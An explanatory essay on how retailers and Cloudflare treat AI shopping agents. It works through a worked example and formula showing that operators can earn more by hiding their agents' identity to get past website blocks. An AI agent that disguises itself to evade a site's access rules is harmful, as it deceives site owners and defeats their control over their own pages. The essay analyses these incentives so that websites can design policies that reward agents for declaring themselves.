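Amazon has banned Muse, while Shopify has decided to welcome it, according to *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026). Their businesses probably explain much of the difference. Shopify supplies software to separate shops, which gain a sale when an agent buys from them, whereas Amazon runs the marketplace itself and sells advertising in it. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to the headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

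Most websites have no policy of their own and use whatever their filtering company offers. Since July 2026, all Cloudflare customers have been able to set separate rules for search, agent and training bots (Cloudflare, *Your site, your rules*, 2026). They can also limit a rule to pages with advertisements.

The defaults matter more than the options, because many owners never change them. Cloudflare's September default admits search crawlers to pages with advertisements but blocks agents and training bots. It applies to new customers and, FutureCIO's *Cloudflare unveils new tools and integrations to help companies adapt* (2026) reports, to existing free customers who haven't changed their settings. Many small websites may therefore block agents from some pages without their owners having considered it.

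Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, hoped the change would encourage companies that use one crawler for several purposes to run a separate crawler for each. Websites can then admit a company's search crawler while refusing its other bots. But a clearly labelled agent can lose access to a page that an unlabelled one could read.

Cloudflare's November controls for personal agents also show a website's owner which agents visit and how many requests each one sends. AiSeek reports that the owner can allow each supported agent, block it, or block it only on pages with advertisements. A newspaper could therefore keep Muse away from its articles but let it buy a subscription. This addresses the newspaper's concern much better than a ban on all software, but it works only on agents that Cloudflare can recognise.

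### When declaring pays

Rules like these can penalise operators whose agents identify themselves. If a website blocks all such agents, only undeclared ones get in, and their operators have no reason to declare them.

An invented example shows how much the treatment of declared agents would have to improve. Suppose an operator's agent tries to make one booking at each of 100 websites, and the operator earns €1 for each completed booking. Forty websites admit declared agents and 60 refuse them. If the agent hides what it is, each website has a 20% chance of catching it. When a website catches the agent, the operator loses the booking and pays another 50 cents, perhaps to replace a blocked network address.

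| What the operator does | Bookings completed | Cost of being caught | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares everywhere | 40 | €0 | €40 |
| Hides everywhere | 80 | €10 | €70 |
| Declares where agents are welcome and hides elsewhere | 88 | €6 | €82 |

An operator that hides its AI agents from every website earns 75% more than one that declares them everywhere. Operators earn the most by declaring their agents to some websites and hiding them from others, so a signed request at a website that welcomes agents is little evidence of how the operator behaves elsewhere.

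The 40 welcoming websites could agree to shut out any operator that others catch hiding. Cloudflare could enforce something like this across its network, as it did when it removed Perplexity from its verified list. But in this example the threat would fail, because the operator could hide from those 40 websites too and still earn €70. The threat works only if more than 70 of the 100 websites admit declared agents, because declaring everywhere then earns more than hiding everywhere. More than half of the 60 websites that refuse agents would have to start admitting them.

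More generally, let *d* be the chance of catching an undeclared agent and *c* the extra cost of being caught, as a fraction of what a completed booking earns. The share *p* of websites that admit declared agents has to satisfy:

*p* > 1 − *d*(1 + *c*)

*p* has to exceed 92.5% if websites catch only 5% of undeclared agents, but only 40% if they catch 40%. Websites that want agents to declare themselves can therefore admit more declared agents, catch more undeclared ones, or raise the cost of being caught. If *d* is 20% and only 40 websites admit declared agents, being caught would have to cost more than €2, four times as much as in the example.

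Operators differ in how much they could lose if caught. Meta could face far worse than a blocked address because it has a reputation and business partners to protect, while a small, unknown operator may lose almost nothing. Amazon's lawsuit increased what Perplexity could lose, and the appeal ruling reduced it again, at least for agents in the user's browser.

Hiding also works less well for agents on cloud machines. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, but could evidently recognise it well enough to show Muse's users a message. Meta began signing some of Muse's requests about three weeks after the block. There is no evidence that the block prompted this, and a signature wouldn't get Muse into a store that specifically blocks it.

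Websites can charge declared agents for admission, and Cloudflare's September announcement included tools for doing so. If all 100 websites in the example admitted declared agents for a fee, the operator would earn more by declaring than by hiding as long as the fee stayed below 30 cents a booking. If the websites could catch only 5% of undeclared agents, that limit would fall to 7.5 cents.
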